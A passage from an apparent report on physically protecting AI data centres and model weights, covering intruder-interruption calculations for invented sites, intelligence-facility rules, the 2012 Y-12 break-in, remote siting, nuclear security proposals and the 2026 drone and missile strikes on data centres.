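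The same holds at site A. Raising the fence's detection chance from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the probability of stopping the intruder in time from 0.59 to 0.68, and cutting the police response to six minutes increases it to 0.92. A flawless sensor on the hall door leaves it at 0.59, so money spent next to the chips, where spending feels most natural, would bring almost no benefit.

Analyzing only one path can also overstate a site's security. Suppose site A has a delivery entrance as strong as its building door but without a sensor. Thieves who use it face a 0.46 probability of interruption, and this figure applies to the whole site because attackers can choose their route. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1* is a training program that maps the routes into a site and identifies those with the lowest probability of interruption.

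### How much delay site B would need

Site B's owner may prefer barriers to a guard force. The table shows the effect of adding barriers inside the data hall, beyond the last sensor, where they delay the thieves after the alarm whichever sensor triggers it.

| Delay added inside the hall at site B (invented) | PI with fixed times | PI from EASI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.02 |
| 31 minutes | 0.5 | 0.48 |
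| 37 minutes | 0.985 | 0.60 |
| 58 minutes | 0.985 | 0.84 |
| 72 minutes | 0.985 | 0.90 |

If the times were fixed, the owner would stop at 37 minutes of delay. When the times vary, 37 minutes only brings site B level with site A, and matching site C takes 58. Barriers that hold the thieves for 45 minutes from the fence alarm, the average police response time, give a 0.46 chance of interruption. An owner who promises to hold out until the police come therefore needs barriers that last well beyond the average response time.

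The delay also has to come after the point where an intruder is likely to be detected. The same 58 minutes between the fence and the building door would give a probability of 0.44, because the fence alarm is the only one before that delay, and it misses half of all intruders.

Responders can stop a thief at any point before the getaway, but they must reach a saboteur before the damage is done. If leaving with the chips takes four of the final nine minutes, an attacker who only wants to wreck the hall needs 11, 9 and 5 minutes after the three detection points. The probability of interruption then falls to 0.30 at site A and 0.62 at site C. An assessor who calculates only the theft would overestimate both sites' protection against the arsonist on site B's list of attackers.

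### Arriving is not the same as winning

Interruption means only that responders arrive before the attacker has finished. Bennett and Sasser assume a force at least large enough to hold the attackers up until reinforcements come, and leave its actual size to other methods. The chance that the responders then defeat the attackers is the probability of neutralisation, PN. The effectiveness of the whole system is the product of the two:

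PE = PI × PN

In the risk equation, R = PA × (1 − PE) × C, PE is the probability that responders arrive in time multiplied by the probability that they then stop the intruders. Suppose that, having arrived in time, a two-officer patrol has a 0.6 chance of stopping the four thieves at site A, and the trained force at site C has a 0.9 chance. PE is then 0.35 at site A and 0.76 at site C. The thieves at site A would succeed about two times in three, even though the police would arrive in time more often than not.

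How much PN matters depends on the attacker's aim. Thieves inside a surrounded building have probably lost even if no officer goes in, since they still have to carry the chips out. A saboteur in the same building can keep breaking things. Police who see four intruders and wait for support may therefore be making the right choice against thieves but the wrong one against saboteurs, without knowing which they face.

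### The rules for intelligence rooms

Thiergart and colleagues take the physical requirements in the SL5 draft from ICD 705 and ask for layers of protection instead of using this arithmetic. The owner places fences, building access controls and controlled areas around each Red Zone, where the protected systems sit, so that an intruder is likely to be noticed before reaching the Red Zone wall. This is known in the rules as Security in Depth. In EASI's terms, it raises the chance of detection at the points where the attacker still has the most left to do.

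For open storage inside the United States, where staff leave material outside locked containers, *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, the US intelligence agencies' construction manual, requires a response to alarms within 5 minutes if there is no Security in Depth and within 15 minutes if there is. Thiergart and colleagues draw on this manual but summarise the limit as 5 minutes. A fenced compound with a controlled gate can count as Security in Depth if the official who approves the room agrees. Under the SL5 draft, that official would be the company's own security chief or site security manager.

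So sites A and C could both pass even with their chips running in open racks, and only site B would fail. A site that just meets a 5-minute limit and one that just meets a 15-minute limit would both comply, but the first has a 0.95 probability of interrupting the hypothetical thieves and the second has 0.39. The manual requires the compound to have the fence and the gate but sets no minimum probability that anyone notices an intruder climbing over. An owner who applies the SL5 draft should keep the 5-minute limit, as Thiergart and colleagues' summary implies, or show by calculation why a longer one is safe.

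The manual states delay in minutes only for certain rooms outside the United States. The outer walls of many rooms there must resist forced entry for five minutes, but the response to a closed-storage alarm may take 15, so the locked containers inside must delay an intruder for the other ten. The 58 extra minutes that site B needs look very demanding compared with those five. For vaults, the manual gives thicknesses, such as eight inches of reinforced concrete, and an assessor has to convert them into minutes of delay against a particular set of tools.

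The rules leave these gaps partly because they have a different purpose. The manual aims to protect material against emanations, observation and disclosure, and to detect unauthorised entry. The owner of a secret plan can change it after learning that someone has read it, but an AI company cannot do the same with stolen weights, so detecting the theft afterwards is worth much less to the company. The arrangements for responders also reflect the manual's purpose. Guards who answer an alarm safeguard the room as far as a written agreement allows, and a cleared person who can inspect the inside may normally take up to 60 minutes to arrive.

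The SL5 draft differs greatly from its source on entry vestibules. The manual only recommends them, where practical, to block the view into a room and muffle sound. Thiergart and colleagues instead base theirs on the NIST catalogue and intend them to stop people from following a colleague in, so they add multi-factor authentication and sensors that detect a second person.

The rules are also about to change. Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) reports that officials withdrew a compliance-planning requirement in May 2026, that the current manual remains in force, and that a coming revision may apply to rooms already approved. Cushman & Wakefield is a property consultancy with an interest in clients building early, but an owner designing a hall now would still be wise to leave some margin.

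### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 financial year. In the early hours of July 28, 2012, three people cut through three fences around its uranium storehouse and defaced the building. *Security Snafu* (Liang, 2012) describes them as an 82-year-old nun and two other antiwar activists.

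On paper this was a strong site. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), the official investigation by the US Department of Energy's watchdog, an assessment two months earlier had credited the alarm systems with a high probability of detection. That was accurate as far as it went, because the alarms did sound that night. The failure came after the sensors had done their work:

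- One officer checked the scene with a movable camera, which policy did not allow for this purpose. The camera showed the intruders, and the officer missed them.
- Another officer silenced an alarm without looking out through the gun port or the viewing glass.
- Officers heard hammering on the outside wall and took it for maintenance, which they said often happened at night without warning.
- A fixed camera covering that stretch of fence had been out of service for about six months.

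Nobody went to look right away. The first officer to arrive stayed in the patrol car on a phone call. He later told investigators that he noticed the three intruders only when they walked up to surrender.

The inquiry traced this to failures that had built up over time. Repairs had fallen behind, and staff tested a camera only by checking that it sent a picture, so nobody knew how long one of its features had been broken. That feature would probably have exposed the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone. A senior official suggested that false alarms and too much reliance on stopgaps had made the guards complacent. Managers had also dropped a planned delay barrier before the building was finished in 2008. Some officials blamed the budget, while one defended the decision, saying the building was strong enough without the barrier.

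That official may have been right about the building, which the intruders never entered, so the episode does not prove that anyone could have reached the uranium. But it shows that a site with good sensors and a large armed force can still take far longer to respond than its plans assume.

EASI can account for an operator's errors of judgement if the assessor lowers the alarm chance. Suppose the operator at site A dismisses half of all genuine alarms. If each dismissal is independent of the others, the probability of interruption falls from 0.59 to 0.38. But an operator who has decided that a deer set off the fence alarm will probably explain away the door alarm too. If one wrong judgement carries over to every later alarm, the probability of interruption is 0.29. Y-12 looks much more like this second case. The formula treats the sensors' chances as independent, so it overstates the benefit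 of several sensors when one tired person interprets them all.

### Where the inputs come from

Bennett and Sasser make the user responsible for ensuring that the inputs reflect the real system, but owners rarely have good inputs. Detection probabilities often come from tests that are easier than an attack. Under the manual for intelligence rooms, a tester walks four steps at about one step per second, and a motion sensor passes if it reacts in three of every four trials. The test does not measure how well the sensor would detect someone trying to avoid it.

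EASI draws the response time at random from its normal range, but an attacker can choose when to strike. Police take an average of 45 minutes over a year to reach Site B, and thieves who wait until both patrol cars are busy elsewhere will always face a response at the slow end of the range. An assessor should run the calculation with the slowest response the attacker could plausibly wait for, as well as with the average.

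PN is even harder to establish, because only a realistic exercise can test it and people compromise exercises. According to DOE inspectors, a 2004 report on Oak Ridge found that two guards had been allowed to see computer simulations of the scenarios before a performance test. Investigators also heard of improper conduct in such tests going back to the mid-1980s. In 2005 they found that guards were spending about 40% less time on combat refresher training than planned and signing for training they had not received. After the 2012 break-in, the DOE Office of Inspector General reported that an inspector had found a copy of a guard test in a patrol vehicle the day before officers were due to take it. If this happens at a nuclear weapons plant, a compute facility's owner should not take a guard contractor's own exercise results at face value.

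The calculation is still useful because some of its conclusions hold even when the inputs are wrong. If the thieves at site B took twice as long as assumed and the fence detected every one of them, the probability of interruption would still be only 0.17, so the owner can act on that result without refining the inputs. At site A, reasonable changes to the assumptions move the probability from 0.59 to anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.9, so its owner should spend money on timing real police responses before spending it on barriers.

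### Attacks that do not fit the model

The model handles well an insider who disables a sensor, because the assessor can set that sensor's chance of detection to zero. The design basis threat for site B includes such an employee. At site A, losing the fence sensor lowers the chance of stopping an intruder in time from 0.59 to 0.47, and losing the building door sensor lowers it to 0.46.

The formula does not help with the technician in the covert attack, who has a valid badge and ten minutes alone with a rack. The intelligence-room manual requires an automatic entry system to admit an unauthorised person no more than once in ten thousand attempts, but the technician is authorised. No alarm sounds, so every a in the formula is zero, and PI is correctly zero however many guards or barriers the owner adds.

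Someone stealing weights covertly over a network follows no path through the building. The closest equivalent to a barrier is the physical cap on outgoing data that Thiergart and colleagues propose, which slows the theft and gives somebody more time to notice. But EASI's inputs are average times for actions like cutting and driving, and nobody has a comparable average for how long an analyst takes to become suspicious.

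An attacker may also target the system that produces the alarms. Gordon and Wyss (2005) compared two methods for assessing sites where computers control the physical security, using the same probabilities of detection, interruption and neutralisation. They regarded PE as well understood in ordinary physical security. However, EASI treats detection at each point on the path as independent, and an attacker who controls the alarm computer can lower the chance of detection at every point at once.

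A drone flies over the fence and may hit its target only seconds after it is detected. Even site C's guards, who are eight minutes away, would arrive after the explosion. The formula gives a probability of interruption close to zero for any site that relies on people travelling to the scene, so protection has to come from the structure itself, spare capacity elsewhere, or defences that act within seconds.

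## What distance and restricted access change

Site B's remote location keeps casual trespassers away, but it also puts the police 45 minutes away. A gate closed to the public keeps out many visitors whom guards would otherwise have to watch. Few of the effects of distance or closure have been measured, so much of the argument has to come from how detection, delay and response work.

### Strangers, sensors and empty land

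A man photographing a fence on a city street could be a tourist, but on a private road 30 kilometres from the nearest town his presence needs explaining, and guards have time to question him. US nuclear sites use this kind of local knowledge when deciding what to report. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed revision of the security rules for reactors and nuclear material, a plant's owner has at most four hours to decide whether an activity is suspicious enough to report. The owner may consider what it knows about the area and its residents, and that judgement is probably easier where few people live.

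A remote site's advantage in spotting strangers shrinks during building work. Barnett and Wilson point out that construction and major upgrades bring in more contractors and equipment, along with temporary access arrangements. On a remote campus that keeps expanding, unfamiliar vans arrive every day, so another one will not seem unusual.

Fewer people near the fence should also mean fewer false alarms, although deer and sandstorms may offset some of the reduction. Suppose the fence sensors at site A produce 40 false alarms a day and those at site B produce 10, and each site faces one real intrusion in ten years. Site A's operators would see about 146,000 false alarms for every real one, and site B's about 36,500. Almost every alarm is false at both sites, so site B's operators have little more reason to believe any particular one. They do have time to look at each one properly, because an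 alarm sounds every 2 hours and 24 minutes on average, compared with every 36 minutes at site A.

Cheap land lets a remote owner clear a wide strip around the fence, but only the ground attackers cross after triggering an alarm gives the police more time. At site B, the police miss the thieves by 30 minutes. To make up that time with land alone, the outer sensors would have to stand 2.5 kilometres from the fence if the thieves walk at 5 kilometres an hour, or 25 kilometres if they drive at 50 kilometres an hour. A ditch or a line of boulders that forces attackers out of their van therefore helps far more than extra land.

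The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also proposes to stop requiring "isolation zones", the clear areas that help staff notice anyone entering a reactor's protected area. It would keep the zones as voluntary guidance because, it argues, better sensors have greatly reduced or removed the need for them. Open ground still helps against a vehicle bomb. By engineers' usual scaling rule, if the distance between the bomb and a wall doubles, it takes about eight times as much explosive to produce the same peak pressure on the wall.

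A closed site with a small staff has fewer badges that could be misused, but also fewer witnesses. The technician in site B's design basis threat needs ten minutes alone with a rack, and would have many more chances to get them on a night shift of three people than on a shift of 30. The owner could require people to work in pairs, but that would offset part of the reduction in staff.

### Help from far away

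Police1's columnist warns that the agency responsible for the first response may have only a handful of officers, even if the operator runs data centres in several states. The columnist gives no response times and wants police chiefs to have more say over new sites. If a county has three officers on duty and sends two to face four thieves with cutting tools, those two might reasonably wait for colleagues from the next county. Site B's owner should therefore measure the time until enough officers arrive to stop the thieves, which could be well over the 45 minutes the first car takes.

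Closing a site to the public can slow the people coming to help. Officers and firefighters need somebody to let them in, and it may be unclear who has the authority to do that after hours, according to Police1. Mike Chapman, the sheriff of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has many data centres, wants operators and public agencies to test whether a dispatcher can reach the right person at 2 a.m. and whether emergency entry works. He would also assign each gap to someone, with a deadline for fixing it. This exercise costs little compared with a guard force, and it would give site B's owner a measured time instead of an estimate.

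Fire crews face the same journey as the police. At site B, the building has to put out or contain a fire on its own for at least 45 minutes, and the crew must still work out what is burning when it arrives. If the fire looks deliberate, the police will want to preserve evidence while the operator wants to restart the machines. Police1 advises settling such conflicts beforehand.

Many remote sites have only one or two access roads. An attacker can delay every responder by blocking the road with a lorry, but thieves have to leave by the same road. Suppose the police have a 45-minute drive, and the thieves drive off at the same speed 15 minutes after the police set out. The two vehicles would meet 15 minutes later. Officers who knew which van to look for could recover the chips even if they were too late to protect the building, so a camera on the access road might be a better purchase than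 another one in the hall. Interception doesn't help against an arsonist, whose damage is already done, or a thief who has sent the data out over a cable.

An owner who hires guards needs many more of them than are on duty at any one time. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before accounting for leave, sickness and training. A response force of five would need at least 21 people, and the ten armed responders that US rules now require at a reactor would need at least 42. In a county with few people, some of those recruits may come from the sheriff's department, so hiring guards could reduce the number of local police.

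Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, cites a security consultant who has seen drones, autonomous vehicles and wheeled humanoid robots patrolling data centres. These machines could help operators judge alarms faster, but people still have to stop intruders.

Guards and technicians may have to live on or near a remote site. People who share meals notice when a colleague is in trouble, though they may hesitate to report a friend. The housing also needs protection. If the relief shift and the off-duty guards sleep outside the fence, one blocked road can cut the site off from both. Housing them inside the fence solves that problem but brings in food deliveries, cleaners and perhaps families, which makes the site less closed.

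### A remote site is not a hidden one

Outsiders regularly find data centres that few people have seen. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the organisation builds a public map of them. Its researchers start with news reports, company announcements and social media, then look for the site in satellite images and local permit records. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with a known Amazon data centre in Indiana.

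A modern AI data centre is hard to mistake for a warehouse because it has rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. Diesel generators normally need an air quality permit, and the application may name the owner and include the site's blueprints. Barnett and Wilson also point to job adverts, supplier relationships and employees' online profiles, which together can reveal a site's contractors and working patterns.

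According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the map covered an estimated 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide by November 2025. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of deployed AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because the researchers mostly map the largest sites first and generally leave out data centres that opened before 2024.

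The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more cautious about what images can do alone. It describes them as poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, and better for following the construction of known ones. Its main case is a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Images from May 2024, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project, showed two fenced construction yards but little that pointed to a data centre. An owner may therefore be able to keep a site's purpose quiet until something, often the company's own publicity, links the land to the company.

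Remoteness probably makes a site easier to recognise. The Federation of American Scientists notes that small and medium-sized data centres in existing buildings or cities may lack the visible features of a large campus. A new hall at the end of a new power line stands out in a desert more than it would among warehouses of similar size in an industrial district.

High-resolution images also help an attacker plan by showing fences, entrances and roads. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so even an attacker in RAND's amateur category, with a budget of up to $1,000, could afford one. Images taken during construction may show enough of the foundations for an analyst to estimate how many rows of racks the finished hall will hold. Older images are easier to obtain than new ones, so adding a roof does not keep the layout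 secret, and Site B's owner was right to assume that its thieves have a floor plan.

Owners have more success hiding who uses a site than where it is. Epoch AI often cannot tell which company rents the chips in a building, because the contracts are secret. It also finds some standard Amazon buildings hard to analyse, because they have no obvious cooling fans outside. An owner should therefore focus on hiding which hall holds the weights, who the tenants are and when the guards change shift. When calculating whether an intruder would be stopped in time, the owner should assume that the attacker has the address and a recent photograph.

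### Reactors that rely on distant police

A small reactor far from any town has much the same problem as site B, and it has a regulator. In March 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted Part 53, a licensing framework for new kinds of reactor. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*, a third-party summary, reports that the framework allows reduced staffing and remote operation. The wider security proposal followed in June. It was still not final in October, when ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* described a different rule as the first major reactor change completed under the executive order behind the overhaul.

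The proposal would remove the minimum of ten armed responders and let each plant decide how many it needs. A plant could also rely partly or entirely on police or other off-site armed responders, though relying on them entirely would need the commission's approval in advance. A plant that chose this option would have to:

- build in enough delay for the off-site responders to arrive and defeat the design basis threat;
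- arrange layers of response, so that no single failure leaves the plant unable to defeat the attackers;
- plan substitutes that give equivalent protection when the off-site responders are weakened or absent;
- give the responders information about the plant, offer them regular training and include them in performance tests.

Edwin Lyman objects in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* that local police are a poor substitute for highly trained private guards, because other duties could delay them and they lack the resources and training to face modern terrorists. The conditions above answer part of this objection, because a plant that plans for its responders' absence is also prepared for their delay.

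His point about training is harder to answer. The proposal would exempt police from the training and qualification standards for a plant's own guards, and a plant can't make sheriff's deputies attend an exercise. The plant must keep written agreements with police, including estimated response times, only "to the extent practicable". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would also cut tactical drills from four a year to two, and have each guard take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year. Every plant would still run at least one full mock attack a year. The commission estimates that the whole package, which also covers matters such as drug testing, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. Those savings are a legitimate reason to change a rule, but they don't show that police would perform as well as guards.

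A compute facility's owner could adopt the four conditions without waiting for a regulator. They would rule out site B as it stands, so its owner would have to add barriers and decide who covers the site when the police cannot come.

Another part of the proposal is harder to transfer. A plant would list its "achievable target sets", the groups of equipment that the design basis attacker could disable, causing a radiation release above the legal limits that nobody could prevent in time. A plant that could show it had none, without counting on guards, operators or sensors, would be exempt from most of the physical security requirements.

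A data centre that runs only openly published models could make a similar claim about theft of weights, because anyone can already download them. An owner with enough spare capacity elsewhere could make the same kind of claim about outages. No such argument works for secret weights, because the owner cannot reverse a theft once the weights have been copied.

The owner could also build where a response force already exists. ExecutiveGov reports that the US Army awarded five companies up to $2.2 billion in August 2026 to build and run very small reactors at military installations. A data centre could likewise be built on a base, where armed help could be minutes away even in remote country. The base's own security would still need testing. Barnett and Wilson point to RAF Brize Norton, a British air base, where intruders in 2025 used fairly simple methods to reach strategically important assets.

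### Sealed and unstaffed facilities

An owner could restrict access so far that people rarely or never enter the facility. Putting it underground, on the seabed or in orbit changes which attackers can reach it and what happens when equipment fails.

An underground data hall has few entrances, which makes them easier to watch, and thick cover stops an intruder from cutting through a wall or roof. Burial doesn't stop a technician with a valid badge, and an attacker can still interfere with the air, power and cooling that come from the surface. Jones quotes Larry Hall, whose company sells bunkers in Kansas, as estimating that an underground data centre takes more than three years to build, against one and a half to three for an ordinary one, and costs about twice as much. Maintenance and expansion are also harder, and few companies have chosen to build underground. Repair crews and firefighters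 have to use the same few entrances, so an attacker who blocks the entrances can turn a small fault into a long outage.

Once servers are sealed in a vessel on the seabed, burglars, arsonists and staff with access badges cannot reach them. A state with divers or submersibles still could, and a ship's anchor could cut the cable to shore. No response force would arrive quickly, so the vessel would have to protect its own secrets, for instance by erasing its encryption keys if anything breached the hull. Sealing the vessel would also help anyone who had already tampered with a component, because nobody would inspect it again until the owner raised the vessel.

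With no repairs, the machines that fail stay failed. If a fraction f of the servers breaks each year, the share lost after n years is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the working servers in a sealed vessel failed each year, about 23% would be lost after five years. The owner could allow for this by installing extra servers at the start. The failure of a cooling pump that serves the whole vessel would be more serious, because all the servers would stop until the owner raised the vessel.

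**In orbit.** Nobody can reach a satellite without a spacecraft, which rules out physical access for nearly everyone on site B's list of attackers except states. A state could damage the satellite with an anti-satellite weapon or jam its radio link. Anyone who took over the ground station could send it commands. Broken servers would accumulate as they do on the seabed, because the owner would have no practical way to bring them back without paying for a servicing mission.

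These sealed designs shift the insider threat to the factory that assembles the equipment and the control room that operates it. They therefore seem better suited to RAND's proposed sites for running finished models, where hardware and software seldom change, than to training clusters, where engineers regularly replace parts.

### The effect on each attacker

The table applies to site B, which is remote, closed to the public and has no armed guards. The on-site force at site C would remove most of the disadvantage against thieves and some of it against arsonists, but would make little difference in the other rows.

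| Attacker | Effect of distance | Effect of closing the site to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Trespassers and vandals | Helps: few people pass by, and strangers stand out | Helps: they have no excuse to be inside |
| Thieves with power tools | Hurts: police arrive after they leave, though a single road may allow interception | Helps a little: they cannot pose as visitors to look around |
| Arsonist | Hurts: fire and repair crews take longer | Helps at the building; no difference at the substation |
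| Criminal group with a recruited technician | Hurts if distance means a smaller staff: fewer witnesses | No difference: the badge is valid |
| Foreign intelligence service copying weights over a network | No difference | No difference |
| Foreign intelligence service altering equipment before delivery | No difference | No difference: staff bring the equipment in themselves |
| Foreign armed forces | Hurts a little: the site is easier to pick out from above | No difference |
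| Host country's government | No difference: it knows where the site is | No difference: it can order the gate opened |

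## Attack from the air and loss of outside supplies

Site B's fence and a gate closed to the public cannot keep out a drone. Before 2026 an owner could treat an attack from the air as far-fetched, but armed forces have since struck data centres in two wars, one between Iran and the United States and Israel, the other between Russia and Ukraine. Assessors can now study attacks on compute facilities with known dates and partly known damage.

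### The strikes of 2026

On March 1, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged, though Georgia Tech (2026) considers it less clear that Iran was aiming at it. Georgia Tech also cites a *Financial Times* report of another strike on an Amazon site in Bahrain on April 1, and an Iranian state media claim of an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai the next day. On July 21, Iran hit Amazon's Bahrain site again, this time with missiles. Goldman (2026), in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, counted at least five data centres that Iran and the United States had attacked by early August. He dates the first Bahrain attack to April 30, which conflicts with the damage that AWS reported there in March. In December, TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026)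 reported that Iran's security chief had again threatened data centres in the region if the fighting resumed.

Russia struck a series of data centres in Ukraine from September. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), a Russian news report, lists attacks claimed by Russia's defence ministry, including strikes on three named facilities during September, Vodafone and Omega Telecom sites in Kyiv at the end of that month, a bank's data centre in early October, and a data centre in Dnipro on the night of December 2. The ministry says these sites served Ukraine's armed forces or security services, but this is the attacker's own account. It had not disclosed the damage in Dnipro. Several Ukrainian internet and hosting providers had trouble after the late-September strikes.

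Ukraine struck back in October. The dates below come from Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026), an Associated Press report. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* covers the second attack, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that the Sberbank site was still under construction.

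| Date in October | Place | Company | What the attack hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex, a search and cloud company | The site of two of Yandex's three supercomputers |
| 9 | Kaluga | Yandex | A 63-megawatt campus, parts of which went offline |
| 11 | Vladimir | Yandex | The third of Yandex's key sites |
| 14 | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank, Russia's largest bank | An unfinished data centre and AI hub |
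| 18 | St Petersburg | VKontakte, a social network | A data centre serving the network |

The companies have said little about the damage. Customers across Russia reported trouble with banking, shopping, navigation and taxi apps. A Sberbank executive said the attack did not affect its services, which is plausible because the building was unfinished. Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*, a Romanian summary of a Politico article, quotes Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, as saying that nobody really knows how bad the damage is. He presumed it was considerable because two data centres were still out of action when he spoke.

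A site's tenants can make it a target. According to Antena 3, Kubo Macak, an expert on the law of war, says a data centre becomes a military objective if it contributes effectively to military operations and its destruction offers a concrete military advantage. Iran justified its July strike by citing Amazon's cloud work for US military intelligence. An owner who rents racks to an army may therefore make an attack more likely for every other tenant in the building. Keeping tenants' names secret helps against spies and thieves, but an enemy who cannot tell which halls do military work may assume that all of them do.

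### How a small hit stops a hall

The Associated Press describes data centres as softer targets than oil refineries, because a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage. In Bahrain in March, according to AWS, a drone that struck near a data centre damaged its infrastructure. An explosion may reach only one corner of a site, but heat, smoke, water and the loss of power can then stop the rest.

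Heat is the fastest-acting threat because servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat and need constant cooling while they run. In a hall with 10,000 cubic metres of air (about 12 tonnes) and servers drawing 10 megawatts, the air would warm by about 0.8°C per second if the cooling failed and only the air absorbed the heat. Racks, floors and coolant absorb much of it, so the real rise is slower, but the operator still has to shut the servers down within minutes. Damage to power or cooling equipment can therefore disable a site whose servers are intact, as noted in Mint's *Decoded* (2026).

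Smoke can damage a data hall even if nothing hits the hall itself. Some data centres save energy by cooling with outside air, and if a fuel tank or a neighbouring building burns, the fans pull the smoke indoors. Soot then settles on circuit boards, where it can corrode them or cause short circuits. The owner can install dampers that close when a detector at the intake senses smoke, but closing them also cuts off the cooling, so the hall needs either a second cooling system that recirculates indoor air or an automatic shutdown.

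Putting the fire out does damage too. Many server rooms have gas systems that smother a fire without wetting anything, but the gas escapes if the attack has made a hole in the wall. Fire crews then use water, which runs down into halls the fire never reached. AWS reported water damage from fire suppression at its Gulf sites, along with structural damage and disrupted power. Fire walls between halls, drains and separate cooling for each hall would limit the spread of damage, and are much cheaper to include during construction than to add later.

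The operator also loses control of the recovery for a while. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes AWS's first notice, in which the company reported that objects had struck a data centre and started a fire. The fire department shut off power to the building and its generators, and AWS was waiting for permission to turn it back on. It expected restoring connectivity to the zone to take several hours. In September it gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in that zone. An owner who waits for a reliable damage estimate before moving work elsewhere may wait too long.

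### Losing several sites at once

Cloud companies group their data centres into availability zones, which are physically separate sites in one region. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the zones back each other up if a fire or power failure stops one of them. In March the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE region at once and impaired one in Bahrain. Customers lost service even if they had followed the standard advice to spread their systems across zones.

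Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that AWS announced the final losses on September 15. AWS could not recover data and resources that customers kept only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones. In Bahrain the loss covered the whole region, although news reports often describe the losses as two facilities. The damage in Bahrain exceeded what AWS had designed its multi-zone services to withstand, according to the status update in The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

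The March strike in Bahrain damaged only one AWS zone, and the region stayed available until a second zone failed in April. AWS had advised customers to move after the first strike, and most had left by then. Yandex had rehearsed an accident that disabled one of its six data centres, but Ukraine hit three of them within four days, so its customers had far less time to move.

Yandex later said that it had restored access to more than 97% of customer data and that the remaining 2.84% could not be recovered. Customers who used its backup tools lost nothing, according to the company's statement in Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. These are the company's own claims, and the one about backups shifts part of the blame to customers. The figures cover lost data but not lost computing capacity. Yandex has since turned on backup by default for every virtual machine,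 sensibly accepting that many people will not do it themselves.

A drill for losing one site fits fires and burst pipes, which rarely strike two cities in the same week. An enemy chooses several sites on purpose. The difference matters a great deal when an owner counts copies of its data. If n copies sit at n sites in one country, the chance of losing all of them in a year is:

P = (1 − c) × pⁿ + c × qⁿ

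- c is the chance that an enemy campaign against the country's data centres takes place that year.
- p is the chance of losing any one site in a year without a campaign.
- q is the chance of losing any one site during a campaign.

Suppose c is 1%, p is 2% and q is 50%. The last row of the table assumes that the enemy cannot reach the copy abroad, so its chance of loss is always 2%.

| Copies (invented figures) | Chance of losing all in a year, no campaigns | Chance with campaigns |
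|---|---|---|
| Two in one country | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 350 |
| Three in one country | 1 in 125,000 | 1 in 800 |
| Two, one of them abroad | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,000 |

If campaigns are included, a single copy abroad protects the data better than two extra copies at home. An owner who ignores campaigns would conclude that a third domestic copy makes its data almost indestructible. Nobody has a good estimate of c, the annual chance of a campaign, for the same reasons that nobody has a value for PA in the risk expression. The owner doesn't need a precise value, though, because with these figures the copy abroad protects the data better than the third domestic copy whenever c exceeds about one in 300.

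Russia made that choice difficult for its companies by requiring them to store data in Russia, while Ukraine had placed critical data on servers in allied countries. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services* reports that much of Ukraine's digital infrastructure runs on AWS, which can move services to another country. Hosting abroad also adds the foreign government and the foreign cloud company to the owner's list of possible attackers.

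Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, reports that a Russian attack on September 23 destroyed the Kyiv data centre of MiroHost, a Ukrainian hosting company that had planned for such a campaign. Its president, Oleksandr Olshansky, says only about one in 20 customers were affected because the company had reserved enough capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, which meant roughly doubling the computing power available to it.

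That price is close to what a simple calculation gives. If an owner has n equal sites and wants the remaining sites to carry the full load after losing k of them, the total capacity must be n / (n − k) times the load. A company with six sites needs capacity of 1.2 times its load to withstand losing one site, and twice its load to withstand losing three. Yandex's drill matched the plan for losing one site, but Ukraine's attack required the plan for losing three. Doug Madory of the security company Infoblox told Stokel-Walker that cost and technical complexity keep many cloud customers from spreading their work across regions.

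### Backing up a model and the machines that run it

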